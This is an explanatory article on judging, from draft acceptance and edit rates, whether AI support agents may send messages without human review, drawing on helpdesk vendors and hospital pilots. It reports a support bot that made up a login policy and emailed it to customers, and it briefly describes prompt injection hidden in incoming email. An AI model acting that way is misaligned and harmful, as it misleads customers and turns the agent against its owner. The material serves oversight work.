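# Draft acceptance and edit rates as evidence for letting AI agents send messages on their own

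## What happens in a draft queue and what promotion changes

Draft acceptance and edit rates measure what people do with messages that an AI agent has written for them to send. Firms use these agents in customer support, sales and other work done by email and chat. The agent, which is software built on a large language model, reads an incoming message, looks up the records it can access, writes a reply and puts it in a queue as a draft. A person then sends the draft unchanged, edits it or discards it. After some weeks or months, the firm has a record of how often its staff did each, and many firms use that record to decide whether the agent may send some messages without human review.

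### One message through the queue

A customer of an online shop writes to ask when her parcel will come. The helpdesk software opens a ticket, its file for the conversation, and routes it to a member of the support staff. Meanwhile, an AI agent sorts the message by topic, searches the help articles and order records, and drafts an answer. In the setup that Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* describes, the draft appears in the ticket as a private note, which the customer never sees. The staff member can copy the draft into the reply box and send it unchanged, edit it first, or ignore it and write something else.

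That staff member is the reviewer. Helpdesk vendors often call the human support worker an "agent" too, so an "agent acceptance rate" in their documentation is the rate at which people accept what the software suggests. Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* describes another helpdesk product, in which the suggestion appears in place of the reply box and whatever the reviewer approves goes out under the reviewer's own name. Nylas, which sells tools for connecting software to email, describes a very simple queue in which each draft is a file in a folder, nothing is sent until the reviewer runs an approve command, and rejected drafts move to a second folder for audit.

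If a draft promises a parcel on Tuesday but the order record lists Thursday, the draft contains a material error, which is a fault that would harm the recipient or the firm if sent. Here, the customer may take the wrong day off work. If the date is right and the reviewer changes "We apologise for any inconvenience caused" to "Sorry about the wait", that is a style edit. Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the sent message. It is two for the date correction and much higher for the reworded apology. Discarding the draft or replacing its substance is an override.

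Every rate is calculated from the log. A usable entry holds the draft as the reviewer saw it, the text sent to the customer, the reviewer's name, the times the draft appeared and the reply was sent, and the message category (a group of similar messages, such as delivery-status questions). Bhonsle (2024), in *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud*, describes such a log for sales emails drafted with Salesforce's software. It stores the prompt, the generated text, and whether the salesperson accepted the text, edited it or asked for another version. An application may translate or split the model's text before the user sees and responds to it, so Salesforce stores the altered version separately.

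Some logs are too incomplete to calculate a rate from. Webex keeps the original suggestion along with any modifications. In February, Zendesk (2026) began showing approved suggestions in a ticket's history, but its guide to that history lists only the approved text and the approver's name, with no entry for a dismissed reply. Someone using the ticket history alone could therefore count the approved suggestions but not the total number offered.

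The unedited acceptance rate is the share of drafts sent exactly as the agent wrote them, and its denominator needs to be stated. If the agent writes 1,000 drafts, and reviewers open 600 and send 540 of those unchanged, the rate is 54% of drafts written but 90% of drafts opened.

### What promotion removes and what it leaves

Promotion is the decision to let the agent send a category of messages without prior review. It need not change the agent. The same model with the same instructions could write the same reply about the parcel before and after promotion. More generally, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much user involvement an agent should require, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities.

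Promotion removes the human check between the draft and the customer. Nylas' *AI-assisted vs. autonomous email workflows* uses this step to distinguish the two kinds of system, and a companion guide by Nylas gives the practical reason: a bad draft can be fixed with one click, but a sent email cannot be recalled. Fortune reported a failure of an autonomous system in April 2025. Users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were being logged out when they switched devices. When they wrote to support, they got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was a bot that had made up the policy, and a wave of cancellations followed. A reviewer who knew the product would have had a chance to stop the email.

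Human reviewers may also have information that the agent lacks. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,760 replies that human staff at the company T-Tech had written about a referral programme. They checked each factual claim against the knowledge base and customer records available to their agent, and could verify only 74.8% of 8,680 claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete on the agent's side. Some records are open only to human staff. A reviewer may therefore catch an error that the agent has no means of noticing, and promotion removes both the review and the reviewer's access to those records.

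After promotion, the firm still has a log of what the agent sent. Customers still complain, repeat their questions or ask for a human. Langfuse's *Customer support chatbot*, a worked example from a maker of monitoring tools, treats repeated questions and requests for a human as routine measurements. The firm can also pay people to grade a sample of sent messages. After T-Tech put its referral agent into service, expert graders found errors of some kind in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, about 12%. That figure includes both serious and minor errors. In an earlier trial of the same agent, Stoianov and colleagues counted critical errors separately and found them in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. But all of this evidence arrives after the customer has read the message, and the firm can no longer measure an acceptance rate because nobody is accepting drafts.

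### Why firms decide by category

An overall acceptance rate can hide problems in the drafts that matter most. If reviewers send 98% of 900 delivery-status drafts unedited but only 60% of 100 refund drafts, the combined rate is 94.2%, which looks fine but isn't accurate for either group. Faults also cluster by topic. In Langfuse's example, corrections are concentrated in troubleshooting because the agent keeps citing an outdated export screen from a stale index of help articles. Drafts on other topics may not have that fault.

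Messages differ in their stakes as well as their error rates. The Nylas guide lists order confirmations, scheduling acknowledgements and routine status replies as suitable for sending unreviewed, and excludes anything that commits the company to money, contracts or legal positions. Zendesk makes a similar distinction between the actions its assistant can take during a conversation. The assistant can look up a shipping status without approval, but a person should approve a refund. Zendesk (2026) introduced the approval option in February. It applies only to actions that administrators mark individually, not to replies.

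The most developed scheme of this kind is for code. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes how the company, which makes incident-response software, sorts proposed code changes into fifty groups, based on ten kinds of work and five tiers of impact. For each group, it tracks the share of the agent's changes that a human approved without asking for revisions. PagerDuty includes the impact tier because the kind and size of a change are poor guides to its risk. For example, a one-line change to billing can do more damage than a long edit to documentation. As of July 2026, the system was still only collecting evidence and had not merged any changes by itself.

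Deciding by category requires sorting each message before a reply goes out, and the sorter, usually another model, can be wrong. If it files a refund request as a delivery question during drafting, a reviewer can fix the odd draft that results. Once delivery questions are promoted, the same mistake sends an unreviewed answer about a refund.

### The inference from acceptance to readiness

The drafting record is a good place to start because reviewers produce it during their ordinary work, with almost no extra effort. Salesforce calls this "implicit feedback". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) makes the same case for edits, which are already in the logs and convenient for users to provide. Asking people for explicit judgements takes more time. At Airbnb, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, had 40 support workers annotate suggested replies during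 normal work, in four steps with a median time of one to two minutes each.

A draft queue's record also comes from real messages, which a test set only imitates. Offline results may not predict live performance. At T-Tech, one version of an agent won 74% of the decided offline comparisons on how well answers matched the templates of human staff. In live use, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, while the version it had beaten closed 84.4%.

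Finally, the judgements come from people who do the job and can see things an automated grader may miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) offers some support from outside customer service. When a model revised flawed answers, giving it users' feedback significantly raised the share of improvements that were in substance rather than style.

When reviewers accept nearly every draft in a category over months of real traffic, that is a serious argument for letting the agent send those replies on its own. The reviewers know the work, have the customer's history in front of them, are free to change any word, and have their names on the replies. Langfuse comes close to this conclusion, saying that the agent "is ready to face customers" once drafts go out mostly unchanged in all categories, though its example also asks for good feedback from the support team.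 Zendesk similarly recommends actions with a high acceptance rate as candidates to run without approval.

An even stronger version of the argument does not depend on how carefully reviewers read the drafts. When a draft went out unedited, the customer received exactly the agent's text, so skipping review would have changed the outcome only for drafts that reviewers edited or discarded. If reviewers sent 98% of drafts unedited, promoting the agent over the same period could have added material errors to at most 2% of messages.

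That bound is correct and useful, but it compares promotion with the drafting stage and doesn't measure how many wrong messages were already going out. Nor is 2% necessarily small. On 10,000 messages a month it is 200, and the worst drafts are likely to be among them. A high acceptance rate shows that the agent is fit to send alone only if three further conditions hold.

Acceptance and edit rates are accurate only if each recorded outcome matches what happened and the drafts counted are the ones the rate is supposed to describe. Zhao and colleagues report an agreement score of only 0.775 when human and model checkers at Airbnb compared support workers' recorded adoption decisions with the replies those workers sent. In one type of mismatch, a worker rejected a draft for its formatting and then used the same formatting. Drafts can also go missing from the count. Zendesk's assistant stops making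 suggestions in a conversation after the reviewer has dismissed three, so it produces no more drafts to reject in the conversations it handles worst.

Acceptance is useful evidence only if it means that someone read the draft and found it right. Three rates describe how far this is true. The draft error rate, *e*, is the share of drafts that contain a material error before anyone edits them. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those faulty drafts that reviewers stop or correct. The needless edit rate, *f*, is the share of sound drafts that reviewers change or discard anyway. Suppose 40 of 1,000 drafts contain a material error, so *e* is 4%. Reviewers stop or correct 30 of them, so *d* is 75%, and they change or discard 96 of the 960 sound drafts, so *f* is 10%. The log will record 874 drafts as accepted unedited and 126 as changed or discarded, but it won't identify the 10 faulty drafts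 among those accepted.

PagerDuty acknowledges that its own measure can't distinguish excellent work from work that nobody examined properly, since both produce a clean approval. Edits don't always indicate a fault in the draft, either. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a support system that logs each text before and after editing, then checks the edits, because some reflect only personal preference or the needs of one case. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates clinicians' useful edits to AI-drafted notes from personal and ungrounded ones. Estimating *e* and *d* therefore requires evidence from outside the ordinary log. A firm can plant known errors in the queue, with sending blocked, to see whether reviewers catch them. It can also arrange blind regrading, in which someone grades a draft without knowing what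 the first reviewer did.

A drafting record is also useful evidence only if future messages resemble past ones. Products and policies change, and so do the models behind the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy, and ties each one to a particular technical setup and working environment because a change in either can invalidate it. The people in the record may also be unusual. PagerDuty expects early adopters to believe in the system and to read ambiguous results in its favour. Promotion can also change which messages arrive. Nylas warns of prompt injection, in which the sender of an email hides instructions meant to make the agent act against its owner's interests. Such a sender has more to gain once nobody reads the reply before it is sent, and the drafting record may contain few or no such messages.

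## Counting accepted, edited and rejected drafts

Vendors of helpdesk software differ on which reviewer actions make a draft "accepted" and which drafts count toward the total, so two firms can each report a 75% acceptance rate and mean different things. A firm can even raise its rate by changing software, without any draft getting better. Someone has to check both definitions before the rate can serve as evidence for letting an agent send messages on its own.

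### What three vendors count

*Suggested replies sent*, a metric in Front's shared inbox for customer messages, counts every suggested reply that staff sent, "no matter how much they were edited". A draft rewritten except for its greeting therefore counts the same as one sent unchanged. *Suggested replies sent (%)* divides this count by all suggested replies. Front's *Copilot report* lists replies sent with minor edits separately.

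Zendesk counts a suggested first reply as accepted when the reviewer presses Tab to insert it, regardless of any later edits. The denominator is the number of suggestions shown, and suggestions the reviewer doesn't accept are marked "ignored". The same dataset covers four other kinds of suggestion, each with its own test of acceptance. A suggested similar ticket, for example, counts as accepted if someone hovers over it. A firm's overall acceptance rate therefore includes these hovers unless the firm filters for first replies.

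That dataset does not include Zendesk's auto assist, whose suggestions appear in place of the reply box. In September, Zendesk (2025) gave administrators separate acceptance and edit rates for each auto assist procedure, a set of instructions for handling one type of request. These rates are more useful because a procedure is close to a message category and administrators can tell edited drafts from untouched ones.

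In Microsoft's *Use Copilot analytics report*, which covers the Copilot assistant in its customer-service software, a response counts as used when someone copies text from it. Copying one sentence is enough, even if that sentence ends up in an internal note. A response isn't counted as used if a reviewer reads it and types the same answer by hand. For emails, Microsoft instead counts the number sent with content that Copilot drafted.

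Suppose a reviewer copies a whole draft into a reply, deletes everything after "Dear Ms Novak", writes a different answer and sends it. Front would count the suggested reply as sent, Zendesk would count it as accepted if the reviewer pressed Tab to insert it, and Microsoft would count it as used. For someone deciding whether to let the agent send messages on its own, it was an override, because the customer got the reviewer's answer instead of the agent's.

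### One log, four rates

For example, one firm received 1,000 eligible delivery questions in a month (those the agent was supposed to draft replies to), and the agent produced 800 drafts. Reviewers sent 600 of them: 450 unchanged, 90 with light edits and 60 with heavy edits. The log lists the other 200 as discarded.

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 450 ÷ 1,000 | What share of the incoming messages got the agent's exact text? |
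| 56% | 450 ÷ 800 | How often did a draft go out as the agent wrote it? |
| 75% | 600 ÷ 800 | How often did reviewers send something that began as a draft? |
| 90% | (450 + 90) ÷ 600 | When reviewers sent a draft, how often did they leave most of it alone? |

All four are correct. The 56%, the share of all drafts written that reviewers accepted unedited, is the most relevant to the promotion decision because after promotion every draft goes out as written. It also means that promotion can add errors in at most 44% of drafts, the 350 that reviewers changed or discarded.

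The 45% is a workload figure. It falls whenever the agent produces no draft, so it is useful for planning staff numbers, but it mixes how often the agent produces a draft with how well it writes. Front's percentage for this log would be 75%.

The 90% rate makes the agent look best and is the easiest to misread, because it excludes discarded drafts. If reviewers had discarded 500 of the 800 drafts and sent 300, 270 of them unchanged or lightly edited, the rate would still be 90%.

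Of the 600 drafts that reviewers sent, 450 went out unchanged, which is also 75%. The match is a coincidence, but a manager who sees only "75% acceptance" on a slide can't tell which of the two rates it is. Reporting the two counts next to the percentage makes this clear.

### Overrides, and drafts that nobody judged

Subtracting the acceptance rate from 100% overstates the rejection rate because it counts every edited draft as rejected. Of the 350 drafts that weren't sent unchanged, 90 had light edits, many of which may have changed only the greeting. An override rate excludes such edits. If 30 of the 60 heavy edits replaced the draft's substance, adding the 200 discarded drafts gives 230 overrides, or 29% of all drafts.

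Two firms with the same 56% unedited acceptance rate can have different override rates. Reviewers with a 5% override rate are mostly adjusting wording, but if the rate is 40%, they are regularly deciding that the agent's answer is unacceptable, and the firm should find out why before it considers letting the agent send messages on its own. Edit distance can't identify overrides, so a firm needs to ask reviewers for their reasons or have someone read the edited drafts afterwards.

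The 200 "discarded" drafts need the same scrutiny. Suppose reviewers read and rejected 50 of them. Another 30 expired unopened because the customer phoned or a colleague replied first. Reviewers left the remaining 120 unopened because they already had a standard reply of their own. Only the 50 rejections are judgements about the agent's work. Reviewers sent 600 of the 650 drafts they opened, or 92%. If they had read and rejected all 200, they would have sent 75% of the drafts they opened. A log whose only statuses are "accepted" and "ignored" would look the same in both cases.

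Counting unopened drafts as rejections makes the agent look worse than the evidence justifies, but dropping them lets reviewers remove awkward messages from the denominator by not opening them. Expired drafts can also make the agent look better than it should. If a queue automatically sends a draft when its time runs out, the log may record an unedited acceptance even though nobody approved the message.

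The share of drafts used can be much lower when measured against all drafts generated than against only those presented. *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a study of drafted replies to patients at a large academic health system, followed thirty primary care physicians from September 2023 to August 2024. The software generated 66,200 drafts and presented 21,073, and the physicians used 2,264. That is 11% of the drafts presented and 3.4% of those generated. The study included a baseline group of messages for which physicians saw no draft, so it would be wrong to count every unused draft as a rejection.

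### Which messages the rate describes

Reviewers also choose which drafts to work from, and this choice can distort the rate even when the log is complete. Suppose a category produces 1,000 drafts, 600 for simple messages and 400 for complicated ones. Reviewers would send 90% of the simple drafts unchanged but only half of the complicated ones. Once they learn this, they start from the draft for 540 simple messages and 60 complicated ones and write the other replies themselves. They send 516 of those 600 drafts unchanged, a rate of 86%. If they had worked from every draft, the rate would have been 74%.

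After promotion the agent answers all 1,000 messages, so 74% is the relevant figure. Even that may be too high, because it assumes that the complicated drafts reviewers skipped were as good as the ones they used. If reviewers glance at a draft before deciding whether to use it, they probably skip the worst ones.

Selection can also make the agent look worse than it is. Experienced staff may type routine answers from memory and use the draft only when they are stuck, so the acceptance rate reflects the hard messages. A firm can check for either pattern by comparing the messages where reviewers used a draft with all eligible messages in the category, for instance by length, attachments and how many times the customer has written before. A stronger check is to require reviewers to start from the draft on a random sample of messages, so that they also judge drafts they would otherwise have skipped.

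### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have publicly tested AI-drafted replies to patients. Patients write to their clinicians through an online portal, and in hospitals that use Epic's record software, a language model can draft the reply. The clinician sees the draft with the patient's message and clicks to start from either the draft or a blank reply.

In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) report an early trial of GPT-4 drafts that followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. They counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked to start with it, and divided the number of drafts used by the number of replies for which a draft was available. Mean use per clinician was 20%. It ranged from 11% among primary-care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists, though those groups had only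 four and eight members respectively.

The 20% is an average of personal rates, so a doctor with two replies counts as much as a nurse with two hundred. The average clinician used 8.6 of 59.4 available drafts, so about 14% of all available drafts were used. The gap is larger in some groups, such as the physicians and advanced practice providers in gastroenterology and hepatology, whose mean personal rate was 24% but who together used under 9% of their available drafts. Both averages are valid, but the pooled one is more relevant to a promotion decision because it describes the typical draft rather than the typical clinician.

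The usage rate here also depends on which replies are counted. Clinicians replied to 12,844 messages, and a draft was available for 75% of them. The software skipped messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf, and technical limits ruled out a further 5%. Clinicians therefore used drafts in about 11% of all replies. The excluded messages were not a random sample of the inbox, and the study provides no evidence of how well the model would have answered them.

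A click on "start with draft" also doesn't show how much of the draft the clinician keeps. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts with what clinicians finally sent, using 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital over sixteen weeks in 2024. Clinicians started from the draft in 529 cases (58%), a much higher share than at Stanford. But only 227 of those replies (43%, or 25% of all replies) kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. The study's abstract says these clinicians used "a large part of the suggested text", but a reply could meet that description by keeping just over a tenth of it.

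The researchers suggest that clinicians may have begun some of the other 302 replies with a mistaken click. The one-tenth cutoff also depends on how overlap is scored. On a second measure of shared words, those 302 replies had a median overlap with the draft of 58%, compared with 16% for replies that clinicians began on a blank page. Some of them therefore probably kept more of the draft than the headline split implies, so 25% is better read as a low estimate of the share of useful drafts.

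The ranking of departments can also depend on what is counted. Gynaecologists started from the draft in 69% of replies and nephrologists in 44%. But gynaecologists kept more than a tenth of the text in 27% of the drafts they started from, compared with 67% for nephrologists. This means gynaecologists kept more than a tenth of the draft in about 19% of all their replies, and nephrologists in about 30%. Ranking the departments by how often they started from the draft would put gynaecology first, although it has the weaker case for letting AI send replies on its own.

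Reviews of this research report similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, seven of them in live record systems, and reported that average use of drafts in the pilots was no higher than 20%. But its summary table includes a hospital where use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up. By then, 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians, so the rise may reflect the change in participants rather than better drafts. Clinicians at that hospital used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal edits or none, and this rate is more relevant than overall use to deciding whether an agent should send messages on its own.

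*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and likewise found that adoption was low and drafts almost always needed edits before sending. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports an exception, a pilot in which mean use was 38% among 323 staff in 13 specialties, with clinicians at 43% and scheduling staff at 33%.

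### Poor drafts or habit?

There is evidence that clinicians leave four in five drafts unused because the drafts are bad. In the Stanford survey, most comments about the drafts' length were negative, as were most comments about their tone. One clinician described a refill request that needed a single short sentence but got almost a whole letter. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 patient messages, in which clinicians started with the draft 19.4% of the time when they saw one. They preferred shorter, more readable and more informative drafts, and use rose modestly as the hospital improved its instructions to the model.

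Missing context is a more serious fault than length. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares model drafts with replies that clinicians wrote, and notes that a mismatch means extra editing if clinicians fix the draft and poor content reaching the patient if they don't. The analysis drew on more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

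But clinicians would also be likely to use few drafts if decent drafts saved them no time, since a doctor who already knows the answer has little reason to read a draft first. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept some of the draft took a median of 53 seconds before starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They then wrote faster, so the total times were almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds respectively.

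A blind test at NYU Langone, the health system where the ten-month study took place, helps to separate the two explanations. For *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) showed 16 primary care physicians a mixture of AI drafts and replies that staff had sent, without telling them which was which. The physicians preferred 69% of the AI drafts and 65% of the human replies to a blank page, so a physician's preference for starting from scratch does not mean that a reply is wrong.

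The 69% can't be compared directly with the 19.4% because Small and colleagues excluded 199 of the 576 messages they reviewed, about a third, where nobody could judge the reply without outside information such as laboratory values. Even if every excluded message would have produced a useless draft, roughly 45% of drafts would still have been worth starting from, more than twice the share that clinicians used in the live system. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the physicians in the test were volunteers and the live study covered other kinds of staff. Still, poor drafts alone don't seem to explain the gap. A result in the review by Hu and colleagues also suggests this. After one hospital revised its instructions to the model, clinicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but didn't use more of them.

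The physicians in the NYU test hardly agreed with each other about which drafts were usable, scoring 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two physicians at Ohio State judged the same 201 drafts. On general messages, one would have used 53% and the other 60%, but they agreed only modestly on which drafts those were, with a kappa of 0.26 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On clerical messages, about paperwork, medications and test results, their rates were again close, and they mostly agreed on which drafts were usable, with a kappa of 0.81. Similar acceptance rates therefore don't show whether two reviewers are applying the same standard.

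The Ohio State results are also evidence against treating high use as a sign of quality. The two physicians would have used about half of the drafts, yet 73% of the drafts had at least one weakness in communication. Many of these weaknesses, such as an awkward expression of sympathy, were not material errors. At the end of the hospital's own pilot, the remaining physicians voted unanimously against adopting the tool because existing software could do much the same and editing drafts added to their mental load.

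Low use in these pilots therefore probably has both causes, and we can't tell from click counts how much each contributed. The Dutch researchers say they collected no data on why clinicians left drafts unused. GPT-4 wrote most of the drafts in 2023 and 2024, often with access to little of the patient's record, and the Dutch hospital had instructed the model to give no medical advice. Today's models would very likely write better drafts, but the time it takes to read a draft and clinicians' attachment to familiar routines have changed less.

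When reviewers use few of an agent's drafts, the firm mainly lacks evidence for deciding whether to let the agent send messages on its own. If reviewers use 20% of the drafts in a category, the firm can't conclude that the other 80% were wrong, but the 20% aren't enough to justify promoting the agent. The firm can ask reviewers why they didn't use a random sample of the remaining drafts, with "wrong", "incomplete", "not needed" and "didn't read it" as separate answers.

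### The counts to report

For each message category, and for each reviewer within it, a firm needs at least these counts:

- eligible messages, and how many of them got no draft, with the reason;
- drafts opened;
- drafts sent unchanged, with light edits and with heavy edits;
- drafts that a reviewer opened and discarded;
- drafts that expired, and drafts that nobody opened;
- overrides.

Each eligible message should have exactly one outcome. In the delivery log, 200 messages got no draft. Reviewers sent 450 drafts unchanged, 90 with light edits and 60 with heavy edits, and rejected 50. Another 30 drafts expired and 120 stayed unopened. These outcomes add up to 1,000 messages. If the total is lower than the number of eligible messages, the log is losing some, and they may well be the ones the agent handled worst. The total excludes overrides because they overlap with rejections and edits.

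Raw counts also show how much evidence there is. Nine unchanged drafts out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but the smaller sample has a far wider confidence interval. This matters most in the breakdown by reviewer, where samples are smaller. The breakdown is still useful because the pooled rate hides differences between reviewers. If one person has sent 300 of 300 drafts unchanged in a category where colleagues change one in five, that person is either getting easier messages or not reading the drafts, yet in the pooled rate those drafts look like the best evidence the firm has.

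## Measuring how much a draft was changed and whether it mattered

In the delivery log, reviewers sent 90 drafts with light edits and 60 with heavy ones. Software usually separates light edits from heavy ones by counting changed characters, which takes almost no effort and gives every draft a score. But the score only measures how much text changed. Someone deciding whether to let the agent send messages on its own needs to know whether the customer would have been worse off with the agent's original draft.

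### Calculating edit distance

A program finds edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, by filling in a grid. If a reviewer changes "due" to "done", the letters of "due" run down the side and the letters of "done" run along the top. Each cell holds the distance between the parts of the two words up to and including that row's and column's letters.

| | (start) | d | o | n | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
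| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| u | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The top row and the left-hand column are simple counts, because it takes four insertions to turn nothing into "done" and three deletions to turn "due" into nothing. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus one (a deletion);
- the cell to the left plus one (an insertion);
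- the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus one if the two letters differ (a substitution) or plus nothing if they match.

The program writes 1 where "u" meets "o" because the diagonal cell holds 0 and the letters differ. The bottom-right cell holds the answer, 2, which counts replacing "u" with "o" and inserting "n".

Two edits are a lot in a four-letter word and hardly anything in a long email. The normalised score corrects for this:

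similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

For "due" and "done" it is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. Identical texts score 100%.

### A reversed answer and a shorter greeting

Suppose the agent writes "We can refund this order" and the reviewer changes it to "We cannot refund this order". The edit adds three characters, and the new sentence has 27, so the edit distance is 3 and the similarity is 89%, even though the draft promised a refund that the firm won't pay.

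Suppose the agent writes, "Dear Ms Novak, Thank you for contacting us today. Your parcel will arrive on Thursday. Please let us know if you need anything else. Kind regards, Tom". The reviewer likes short emails and deletes the thank-you and the offer of help, leaving "Dear Ms Novak, Your parcel will arrive on Thursday. Kind regards, Tom". This removes 81 of the 150 characters, for a similarity of 46%, but Ms Novak learns the same thing from either version.

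Front's metric *Suggested replies sent with minor edits* counts replies that are more than 70% similar to the suggestion, based on character changes. The definition doesn't give a formula, but if Front uses the normalised score, the reversed refund would count as a minor edit and the shortened parcel email wouldn't. A manager who treats minor edits as near-acceptances would then count the refund draft as evidence for promotion.

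A reviewer could even change the answer completely and still meet a 70% threshold. In the parcel email, the only sentence with new information is 36 characters long. If the reviewer replaced it with another sentence of the same length, such as one saying that the parcel is lost, the similarity would still be at least 76%. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a single "not" makes up a smaller share of a longer message. At 95%, the rule would flag the refund reversal only in messages of 60 characters or fewer.

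### Counting words or comparing meanings

The same calculation works on whole words, so changing a long word counts the same as changing a short one. Some measures divide the number of word edits by the length of the longer text, and others by the length of the sent text.

| Measure | "can" to "cannot" | Shorter greeting and closing |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, divided by the longer text | 89% | 46% |
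| Words, divided by the longer text | 80% | 44% |
| Words, divided by the sent text | 80% | −25% |

All three give the harmful draft the better score. One figure is negative because the reviewer deleted 15 words and sent 12, so there were more edits than words left. The "share of words retained" is therefore comparable between two products only if both use the same denominator.

Other measures count the words two texts share, regardless of order, so "Anna pays Tom" and "Tom pays Anna" count as identical. At the Dutch hospital, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues got 0.86 on such a measure for the replies that kept more than a tenth of the draft, and took this to mean that clinicians had used 86% of the suggested text.

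Sentence embeddings are meant to compare meaning directly. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and a program calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The shortened parcel email should score high and the reversed refund low, but embeddings often respond more to wording than to meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a check in live use that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, although the check flagged only scores below 0.60. The check was worst at detecting when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, either of which could matter a great deal in a message about a refund.

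Frias's explanation is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. But when reversals and paraphrases shared the same amount of wording, the two strongest embedding models ranked the paraphrase as closer to the original in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The best cutoff still changed with the amount of shared wording, so no single cutoff worked well. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, though *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also reports that most general-purpose embeddings failed a simple test with a negated sentence.

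The choice of measure can change the result by a factor of ten or more. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared summaries of 100 hospital stays before and after editing. Editing changed the model's summaries by an average of 31.5% as measured by normalised edit distance, but by 2.4% on a measure of meaning. Most of the edits may have been cosmetic, or the measure of meaning may have missed some substantive ones. Summaries written by physicians changed more, by 44.8% and 4.9% on the same two measures, so a heavily edited draft isn't necessarily worse than what a person would have written.

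### What post-editing taught translation researchers

Translation companies have long paid people to correct machine output, known as post-editing, and researchers have used the corrections to score translation systems. The standard measure is the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which Snover and colleagues introduced in 2006. As *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) describes it, an annotator finds the fewest insertions, deletions, substitutions and phrase moves that make the translation acceptable, then divides their count by the number of words in the acceptable version.

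Some researchers objected that direct human ratings were more reliable, according to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019). *MLQE-PE* (2020), a collection of rated and post-edited translations, contains examples of both ways the edit rate can mislead. One translation turned metal "bars" into a "pub", which ruined the sentence but took little editing to fix. Another was literal but correct, and the editor rewrote much of it for fluency. On average, though, translations with better ratings needed fewer edits. A falling edit rate over thousands of drafts is therefore some evidence of improvement, provided the reviewers haven't changed, but the edit rate of a single draft doesn't show whether that draft was safe to send.

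Low edit rates can also come from editors missing errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had a group of subject specialists and a group of translators and linguists edit French machine translations of research abstracts. The translators' average edit rate was only 8%, more than ten points below the specialists'. Annotators then checked 24 abstracts that both groups had edited. Of about 355 faults in the machine's text, the specialists had properly corrected 72% and the translators 54%. There were only four translators, and the specialists were often working on their own papers. But reviewers in a draft queue also vary in how well they know the product, and a low edit rate from those who know it less well would look like good drafting.

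Post-editors also anchor on the draft, so it shapes what they write. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) describes translators as "primed" by the machine's output, so traces of it should remain in the finished text. The same can happen in customer support. A reviewer who would have offered Ms Novak a replacement parcel might read a draft that only apologises, fix a comma and send it. The edit distance would be 1, even though the draft is very different from the reply the reviewer would have written without seeing it.

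Anchoring causes a further problem when a firm replaces its model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon upgrades its translation systems while its stored human corrections are of older systems' output. Those corrections keep the old system's vocabulary and sentence patterns, and the new model may already write better translations. Scoring the new model by its distance from the old corrections can therefore penalise it for improving. For the same reason, a firm shouldn't judge a new agent by how closely its drafts match reviewers' edited versions of the old agent's drafts.

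### Why edit distance also measures the editor

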